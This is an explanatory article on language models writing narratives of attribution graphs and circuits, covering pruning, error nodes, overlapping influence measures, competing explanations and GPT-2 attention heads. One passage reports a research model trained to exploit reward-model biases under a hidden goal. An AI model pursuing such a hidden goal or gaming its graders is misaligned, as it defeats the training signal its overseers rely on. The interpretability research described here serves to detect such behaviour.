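# Language-model-written narratives of circuits and attribution graphs

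## What an attribution graph is and what the narrative must explain

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that led a language model to its output on one prompt. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the state first and then the capital, or reproduced a sentence memorised in training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution graph for this prompt, with a group of internal units that respond to Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin".

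Roughly, the main part of that graph shows that the word "Dallas" activates units for Texas, and the word "capital" activates units that push the model toward naming a capital city. Together, these two sets of units activate units for saying "Austin", and the model outputs "Austin". A narrative is text like this, which explains step by step how a model reached its output. People wrote the early narratives by hand, but researchers now also use language models to write them. The target model is the one whose computation needs explaining, and the writer model reads the graph or other measurements and writes the explanation. Some writer models answer once from fixed data, while others work as agents, choosing and running their own tool calls over several rounds. Often another language model, the judge model, grades the result.

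### From a model to a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token passes through a stack of layers. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information at a single token position. Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, and each head has an attention pattern that sets how strongly it draws on each earlier token. MLP layers are made up of neurons, most of which respond to several unrelated things, so a map made of neurons is hard to read.

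In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder, a helper network that imitates the MLP layers using a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often responds to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. Their transcoder was cross-layer, meaning that a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

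Replacing the target model's MLP layers with the transcoder gives an imperfect copy, called the replacement model. To correct the copy for a given prompt, researchers add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position, and they freeze the attention patterns at the values the target model produced on that prompt. The corrected copy gives exactly the target's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently. Freezing the attention patterns, along with some scaling factors, also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so researchers can calculate it exactly.

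Those effects are the edges of the graph. The weight of an edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A source with activation 3 and connection strength 0.5 contributes 1.5. The edges coming into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the error nodes, which stand for the corrections. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no incoming edges and no readable meaning, so a path traced back to one simply stops.

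Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that least influence the output. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The nodes that matter for a given behaviour, and the connections between them, form the circuit.

### How a person reads it

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that human analysts often search backward from the output. In the Dallas graph, an analyst would click on the "Austin" node, see which nodes contribute most to it, pick one of those and repeat.

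The analyst labels each feature with a short description of what it does. To write the label, the analyst uses the interface to see which passages of text activate the feature most strongly and which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Features in early and late layers tend to be easier to label than those in the middle. Many early features respond to one particular word, and late features promote particular tokens, so they get labels such as "say Austin".

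Several features often play the same role. On a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Because the model was producing the acronym, only the initial D mattered, so they merged the three into a supernode, a group of features treated as one step. Such grouping requires judging what matters on a given prompt. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

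The last step is intervention, which means changing an internal part of the target model and watching what happens to the output. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question asked about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

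Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can pick out the key mechanisms in an attribution graph in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation sometimes takes longer. Patel and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of one to two researcher-hours per fully annotated graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives a few hours for prompts of only tens of words and suggests AI assistance as one way to scale up. These estimates come from practice rather than timed trials, and the one-to-two-hour figure describes cases where the method worked. Still, they show that the time people need to read graphs is a bottleneck. Users of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, had generated over 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues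 reviewed the field in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). Reading 7,000 graphs at one to two hours each would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

Besides the complaint about time, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes circuit interpretation as ad hoc, with researchers piecing together text examples and interventions case by case. An automated procedure at least follows the same steps every time, so researchers can measure how well each one works.

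### From single neurons to whole graphs

Researchers were using language models to describe the insides of other language models before these graphs existed. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. One description, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, read "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". The researchers scored each description by using it to simulate the neuron's activations and comparing those with the real ones. OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons and reported that GPT-4 still did worse than people. Each description covered one neuron and did not explain how the neurons combined to produce an answer.

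Two papers that Anthropic published on March 27, 2025 traced the connections between a model's features. *Circuit Tracing* described the method, and much of the testing used an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied the method to Haiku. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library built by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, where anyone could make and annotate graphs of small open models without writing code.

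In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used that library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They again found Texas features, then suppressed them and amplified California features. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. So the finding isn't unique to Haiku. But labelling features and forming supernodes remained, in their words, "highly manual processes".

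### Four kinds of claim

The short narrative about Austin reads as one smooth account, yet it mixes claims that need quite different evidence.

The first claim to check is the label, that these features mean Texas. Supporting it requires looking at text where the features are weakly active as well as strongly active, and checking that the label predicts their activity on new text. A few striking examples can mislead even experts. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could catch the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity over every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody can plot a Texas feature's activity over every possible text. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in the state, which matters little on this prompt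 but might matter a lot on another.

"The Dallas features activate the Texas features" is a claim that one node drives another. A strong edge is evidence for this only in the replacement model. To show that it holds in the target model, someone has to suppress the Dallas features there and measure the Texas features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for many pairs of features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the effect of switching off the upstream feature. With a correlation of that size, an edge is worth following up but still has to be tested in the target model.

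In constrained patching, the main form of intervention in these papers, researchers hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer. Any effect they measure before that layer must agree with the direct effects in the graph, so the agreement is no evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

Checking each link is not enough to support a claim about a whole chain (Dallas led to Texas, which led to Austin). The Texas features might respond to "Dallas" and also affect the answer without their response to "Dallas" causing that effect. The California swap is strong evidence here because it changes only the middle step and yields a specific new answer that the chain predicts. Long chains are more doubtful than short ones. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the replacement and the target, the effects one layer later were fairly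 similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Readers also infer from a tidy chain that nothing else mattered, though narratives seldom include this claim explicitly. The claim is false for the Dallas example, where Lindsey and colleagues found direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" that bypass Texas. They say the two-step reasoning exists alongside this shortcut.

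A narrative can pass an intervention test and still leave out most of the cause of an answer. In one example, researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the automatic graders used in training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for the graders' biases changed the answer to "vegetables", so a narrative that attributed the answer to the model's hidden goal of exploiting those biases would pass the test. But the pathway from those features was weak, and ordinary recipe features with no link to them contributed more to the answer.

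Testing this last kind of claim takes two measurements: sufficiency, which is whether the cited parts account for the output by themselves, and comprehensiveness, which is whether removing them destroys it. Both are needed because a model with two parallel routes to "Austin" may lose one and still give the right answer. Testing also has to account for everything the narrative left out, including error nodes and the many weak paths that pruning removes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure the sufficiency of their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. That's reasonable for an illustration, but it means that a writer model imitating those diagrams is following examples that nobody tested for completeness.

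### What Anthropic reported about the limits

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They add that the published cases are the successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate may be the most important number in the two papers for anyone automating the work. A human analyst can set aside a graph they can't interpret, but a writer model instructed to explain every graph will produce a paragraph for the other three quarters too, unless it is given a way to decline.

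Another much-quoted figure is that the replacement model matches the original model's output about half the time. This was measured with the largest transcoder trained for the 18-layer model, not Haiku. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the score. The figure also describes the replacement model before it is corrected for a particular prompt. In an attribution graph the output always matches because error nodes make up the difference, so it is more useful to measure how much influence runs through those nodes, which is sometimes nearly all of it. When Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

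Attention is the largest gap in the original method. The graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows little more than that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct.

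On July 31, 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) published a way to explain why an attention head attends where it does, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The score that governs how strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a product of the information at both. The researchers split the information at each position into features, expanded the product, and ranked the pairs of features by their contribution to the score. For "Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in those heads, the model produced generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended more strongly to positions that carried a "correct answer" feature.

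The extension has drawbacks. It uses a different kind of helper network, and effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. It also can't yet automatically identify why a head ignored the other positions. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues still listed attribution from attention patterns as a future addition to the open library. A model writing from that library's graphs therefore had no data on why a head attended where it did and could only guess at the reason.

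Graphs also show only active features by default. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. When the model wrongly answers a question about someone it knows nothing about, part of the explanation is that these features were inactive, so the graph has no nodes for them.

Anthropic's researchers treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses about the target model that must be tested with interventions. A review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organizations adds that each graph is an "execution trace" of one prompt. It can show how a model added 57 and 39 without showing how the model adds in general. The review lists as open questions how well language models can interpret attribution graphs and how much the right prompt and tools could improve their interpretations.

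## From one small graph to a paragraph: a worked example

Making a narrative from an attribution graph takes five steps. A person or program prunes the graph, labels the remaining nodes, writes out the nodes and edges as text, and gives that text to a writer model with an instruction. The writer model then returns a paragraph. Information can be lost at any step before the last, and a writer model given only the text can't recover it.

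The step from graph to paragraph is hard to follow in a real graph. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, counted 1,182 features in the graph for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, even after filtering by influence. This example therefore uses an invented graph for the same prompt, with numbers that no model produced.

### The invented graph

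| Receiving node | Source | Share of input |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" (the output) | "say Austin" | 0.40 |
| "Austin" (the output) | "capital" | 0.25 |
| "Austin" (the output) | the token "Dallas" | 0.15 |
| "Austin" (the output) | error nodes | 0.20 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" | 0.50 |
| "say Austin" | "capital" | 0.30 |
| "say Austin" | error nodes | 0.20 |
| "Texas" | the token "Dallas" | 0.70 |
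| "Texas" | error nodes | 0.30 |

A share is the fraction of a node's total input that arrives along one edge, so the shares into each node add up to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, every edge is positive and nothing feeds into "capital".

Multiplying the shares along a path gives the fraction of the output node's input that the path carries. The path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" to "Austin" carries 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.14, and the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" carries 0.15. "Capital" has two paths, one direct and one through "say Austin", which together carry 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.37. Error nodes enter at three places and together carry 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.34.

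These four amounts add up to 1 because every path traced back from "Austin" ends at "Dallas", at "capital" or at an error node. The chain through Texas, the most interesting part of the graph, accounts for the smallest of them.

The unexplained share in a real graph can be larger than the third in this example. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on "telephone" came from the words of the prompt through readable features, and the other 39% was unexplained.

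### Adding up paths of every length

Nobody can list all the paths in a graph with a thousand nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues calculate them together:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A is a matrix with one row for each receiving node and one column for each source. Each entry is the absolute value of an edge weight divided by the total of the absolute values for all edges into the same receiving node, so the entries are shares like those in the table above. I is the identity matrix. A² contains the combined strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, A³ contains the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The sum ends because edges only run forward through the model.

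For "Dallas" and "Austin", the entry in A is 0.15, from the direct edge. The entry in A² is 0 because no two-edge path joins them, and the entry in A³ is 0.14, from the chain through Texas. These add up to 0.29, the entry in B, which is the total influence of "Dallas" on "Austin". If the model assigned probability to several outputs, the calculation averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

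Ameisen and colleagues found some evidence that influence reflects a feature's effect in the target model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did.

The measure can mislead a writer model because influences overlap. In the invented graph, "say Austin" has an influence of 0.40, "capital" 0.37, the error nodes 0.34, "Dallas" 0.29 and "Texas" 0.20, which add up to 1.60. The 0.20 for "Texas" is part of the 0.40 for "say Austin", and most of it came from "Dallas". A writer model that treats these numbers as percentages of a whole will count the same influence two or three times.

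Absolute values also hide opposing effects. Suppose a node receives +8 from "Texas", +2 from "capital" and −5 from "say Houston". Its net input is 5. The absolute values add up to 15, so "say Houston" has a share of 0.33 and appears to be the second-largest contributor, although it reduces the node's input. Switching it off would double the net input. In a real graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have negative edges to "football", so a table of absolute shares would show them as causes of "football". Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but that removes the opposing effects from the numbers. The simplest remedy is to keep the signs and give them to the writer model alongside the shares.

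### What pruning removes

The usual procedure prunes nodes first and then edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep those that together account for about 80% of it. Among the remaining edges, they keep those that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. They call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph small enough to read. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

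They also show what happens on one acronym prompt as the node threshold changes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers its completeness by 17 points, though nothing in the smaller graph looks unfinished.

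A cruder rule would cut every edge with a share below 0.20. In the invented graph, this removes only the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin". That edge carries 0.15 and the whole chain through Texas carries only 0.14, but the chain survives because each of its edges has a share of at least 0.20 at the node it enters.

The edge rule used by Ameisen and colleagues avoids this mistake by multiplying each edge's share by the influence of the receiving node. The direct edge then scores 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, and the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" scores 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, so pruning would remove the "Dallas" to "Texas" edge first. This is a better way to rank edges than local share when shortening a graph to fit a prompt.

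The better rule still fails when influence is spread across many small features. Suppose the 0.15 ran from "Dallas" to "Austin" through 150 minor features, each carrying 0.001. All 150 would rank at the bottom, and the 80% node threshold would remove them all, even though together they would carry more influence than the chain in the narrative.

### From labels to text

After pruning, the features need to be labeled and grouped into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Patel and colleagues ask a language model to group the features using their descriptions. *ADAG* has a language model propose descriptions based on attribution scores, then tests whether another model can predict those scores from the descriptions.

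A narrative can be wrong even when each of its labels is probably right. If it depends on four labels, each right with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent, all four are right with probability 0.41.

Merging features also means merging their edges. Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average over the features in the receiving group, giving more weight to those that get most of their input from outside the group. The average can describe the group reasonably well without matching any single feature in it.

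Error nodes survived the cut in the invented graph, since none of their shares is below 0.20. They drop out at this point because they have no label, and a list of labelled steps has no natural place for them. If a program then rescales the remaining shares so that they again add up to 1, the writer model might receive this:

```
Text: Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is
Output: Austin

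Dallas      -> Texas        1.000
Texas       -> say Austin   0.625
capital     -> say Austin   0.375
say Austin  -> Austin       0.615
capital     -> Austin       0.385

Explain in a short paragraph how the model reached its output.
```

By these numbers, the chain through Texas carries 1.000 × 0.625 × 0.615, or about 0.38. Its true share is 0.14, so removing one edge and the error nodes has nearly tripled its apparent share.

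### Checking the narrative sentence by sentence

A writer model might plausibly return the following paragraph, which is also invented:

> The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas. These features and the word "capital" together activate features for saying "Austin", which produce the answer. The word "capital" narrows the answer from anywhere in Texas to its capital city. The model therefore reached the answer in two steps rather than from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

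It is clear, and it follows closely from the text that the model received. The table compares it with the full graph.

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" activates features for Texas. | Supported | "Dallas" supplies 0.70 of the input to "Texas". The other 0.30 is error. |
| Texas and "capital" activate "say Austin", which produces the answer. | Partly supported | They supply 0.80 of the input to "say Austin", but "say Austin" supplies only 0.40 of the input to the output. |
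| "Capital" narrows the answer to a capital city. | Partly supported | "Capital" is the largest source, at 0.37. The edges give the size of its effect and not its function, and about two-thirds of it bypasses "say Austin". |
| The model used two steps and no memorised link. | Unsupported | The direct route carries 0.15 and the chain 0.14. Another 0.34 has no explanation. |

"Supported" here means only that the sentence matches the graph, not that an intervention has confirmed it.

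The unsupported sentence is the one most readers would remember, because it answers the question that made the prompt interesting. It is also a reasonable inference from the text the writer model received, which contains no direct route. The fault is in the input, so neither telling the writer model to be careful nor using a better one would fix it.

The same sentence would also be wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut in the real Dallas graph. Such direct edges are common. In the Michael Jordan graph, for example, the features for Jordan and for "sport" connect to "basketball" both directly and through intermediate steps.

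With the shares, the second route and the remainder restored, the paragraph could read:

> The word "capital" accounts for 37% of the influence on "Austin", about two-thirds of it directly and the rest through features for saying "Austin". "Dallas" accounts for 29%, of which 14% passes through features labelled Texas and then the features for saying "Austin", and 15% goes straight to the output. The remaining 34% comes from error nodes and is unexplained. The graph is consistent with both two-step reasoning and a memorised link. Suppressing the Texas features would show how much the answer depends on the two-step route.

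This version is longer and less satisfying. To write it, the model would also need the total share of whatever pruning removed and the error share for each node in its input. Both are available from the calculation that produced the graph.

### Several explanations can fit the same behaviour

Suppose that pruning lost nothing and the graph had no error nodes. A narrative could still be one of many that fit equally well.

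Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one network, most of them incompatible with one another.

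Each could become a tidy paragraph. One writer could say that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another could say that it checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and accepts either case.

The median number of explanations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

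Unlike these circuits, an attribution graph doesn't have to be picked from thousands of candidates, because the calculation yields a single graph for a given transcoder and prompt. The choices come before, in training the transcoder, and after, in pruning and grouping, and they can change the resulting narrative. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary ones, trained separately for each layer. The layer-by-layer graph had a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in the first layer. The layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. Accurate narratives of these two graphs would describe different processes in the same model.

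How much this matters depends on whether different circuits implement different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they implement the same one. The researchers studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must produce D. Using words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open models used in research. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models that used different parts for two different rules, and their method detected the difference. They conclude that extraction returns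 one of many interchangeable circuits. On this view, two narratives could name different parts and both describe the copying correctly.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make when studying a circuit in GPT-2 small, including how to switch parts off and how to score a circuit. Every option came from a published implementation. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A fixed program, rather than a language model, turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers dominate and how spread out the circuit is. Of 15,840 planned combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late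 layers.

Some of that disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The figure was 38% for random circuits, so the real circuits did carry information. But they weren't interchangeable in the way Bayat Makou and colleagues describe, because agreement in what the circuits did was close to chance.

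The two results can be reconciled because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method the same and changed the inputs, while Mahale mostly changed the method. In Mahale's data, too, changing the sampled prompts made almost no difference, whereas holding the scoring metric constant reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%. Each study covers a narrow range of tasks, and neither used attribution graphs. Still, they suggest that a narrative should state the analysis settings it relies on, and that claims about where something happens should be checked under other settings.

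*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) comes closest to the Dallas example. Its prompts were two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. In three models with one to two billion parameters, Yavuz picked 12 neurons per question and replaced their activity with that from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, to the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

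Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. Two rival narratives could therefore name different subsets as the place where the model computes "Simba", and both could pass an intervention test.

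In another experiment by Yavuz, setting 12 neurons to zero on questions about capital cities reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But those neurons had nearly the same activity on every question, and swapping in their values from other questions changed almost nothing. They affected the answer but carried no detectable information about the particular city. If a writer model had labelled them "Paris", setting them to zero would have appeared to support the label.

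Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the pragmatic option of requiring only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help control it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition and argues for combining several models suited to different purposes. That is a fair defence of having one narrative about features and another about attention heads, but it doesn't help with the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the level of description constant, so the explanations do conflict.

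*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests choosing between valid explanations by qualities such as simplicity and being hard to vary, meaning that changing a detail would spoil the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) partly accepts this but replies that many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for accuracy and small size. In its example, two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other, so they can't be ranked by simplicity. Choosing by simplicity is riskier still for language-model-written narratives, since a narrative may be short because pruning removed whatever would have complicated it.

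### Readable labels from random models

A graph full of readable labels also gives the impression that someone has found the model's real concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether good labels are evidence that someone has. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained normally and others with random weights, which had learned nothing. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders, helper networks that break a model's activity into features much as transcoders do. A language model labeled 100 features per autoencoder, then had to use each label to tell whether highlighted words in new text activated the feature.

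In many settings, the labels for random models scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in larger ones.

A further control suggests why. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random code in place of its usual one, scores fell to around chance. In an ordinary random model, "Dallas" always enters with the same code, and the random layers always scramble it in the same way. A feature can therefore respond reliably to "Dallas", which makes "mentions of Dallas" an accurate label even though the model has learned nothing about the city.

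The features did differ between random and trained models. Those from random models mostly responded to one word or a handful of words at every depth. In trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score isn't enough to show that autoencoders have found something real in a trained model. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real there.

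The tests covered labels on single features, not whole attribution graphs, and a random model wouldn't output "Austin". Still, the result affects some labels in the Dallas narrative more than others. A good score for a "Dallas" feature is weak evidence that the model learned anything, since a feature in a random model could score well too. A feature that responds to Houston, the Alamo and the state legislature as well as to "Texas" would be harder to get from random weights. The label score doesn't separate the two cases, so a writer model that receives only labels and scores lacks the information to determine which kind of feature its story depends on.

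## Sentences about attention heads in GPT-2

A writer model can produce a narrative without a graph. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) gave a writer model a few facts about attention heads in GPT-2 small and asked for one or two sentences on why GPT-2 chose a particular word. Mahale picked the heads by intervening on GPT-2 directly, so no transcoder could introduce errors. The study's scores mostly don't measure whether the sentences were true.

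### A task with a known circuit

The task is indirect object identification, the same as in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", as the next word rather than "John".

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the model's method to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use that information to steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

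Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". When they switched off all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suspect the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

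This circuit is a good choice for a first test of model-written sentences because a detailed account of it already exists. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows a drawback, which is that GPT-5 can recite the heads and their roles from memory.

### Choosing six heads

Mahale ranked the heads by activation patching, which requires three runs of the model. The first uses the original prompt. The second uses a corrupted prompt with the names swapped, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one head's output with its output from the first run. If the model's preference moves back toward "Mary", that head carried information that mattered. The formula for the size of the effect is

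effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference. A value of 0 means that patching the head changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

The logit difference averaged 3.36 on the original prompts and −3.53 on the corrupted ones, a gap of 6.89. The most important head was L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), with an effect of 17.4% of that gap. Given these averages, patching it moves the logit difference from −3.53 to about −2.33, so "John" still has the higher logit.

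| Role according to Mahale | Heads, with the effect of each |
|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H9 (17.4%) and L9H6 (6.3%) |
| S-inhibition | L8H10 (12.3%) and L7H3 (10.3%) |
| Backup name mover | L10H6 (8.9%) and L10H0 (6.2%) |

Mahale based the roles on the earlier study rather than testing them again. The role given for L10H0 doesn't match that study, in which Wang and colleagues count it among the three main name movers.

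The six effects add up to 61.4%, which Mahale describes as the share of the logit difference that these heads account for. But S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name movers attend to, so some of the effect of L8H10 is also part of the effect of L9H9. Adding the effects therefore counts some of the same change twice, as adding influences in an attribution graph does.

The 50 prompts came from 25 pairs of names and two sentence patterns, one about a drink at the store and one about a flower in the park. GPT-2 small answered all 50 correctly, so no sentence in Mahale's study had to explain a mistake. The model got 79.7% right on the more varied prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The right answer was also the first name in every prompt in Mahale's study, so "L9H9 copies the first name" would fit the results as well as "L9H9 copies the recipient's name".

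### Two sentences about Mary

Mahale compared the writer model, which the paper doesn't name, with a fixed template on 30 prompts. The writer model received the heads' names, their attention percentages and GPT-2's confidence in its prediction. Mahale doesn't list the patching effects among these inputs, although they are the causal measurements.

For the example above, the template produced "The model predicts 'Mary' because L9H9 and L9H6 attend to it with high attention" and a statement that the heads copy the indirect object. The writer model wrote that "L9H9 attends to Mary with 66.5% attention while giving John only 7.0%", and that this is how the head identifies Mary as the recipient.

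The second sentence, from the writer model, is more specific but covers less of the circuit. It cites one head with an effect of 17.4%, while the template cites two with a combined effect of 23.7%. It also leaves out that name movers copy the name they attend to.

Neither sentence mentions the S-inhibition heads, whose effects add up to 22.6%. That's a serious omission, because those heads cause L9H9 to attend to Mary rather than John. In the account by Wang and colleagues, earlier heads detect the repeated name, and L9H9 copies the other one. The writer model instead described L9H9 as identifying who receives the drink, which attributes a process with several steps to a single head.

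These are only sample sentences. The writer model's explanations averaged 47 words, about twice the length of this one, so others may have covered more.

### A quality score for wording

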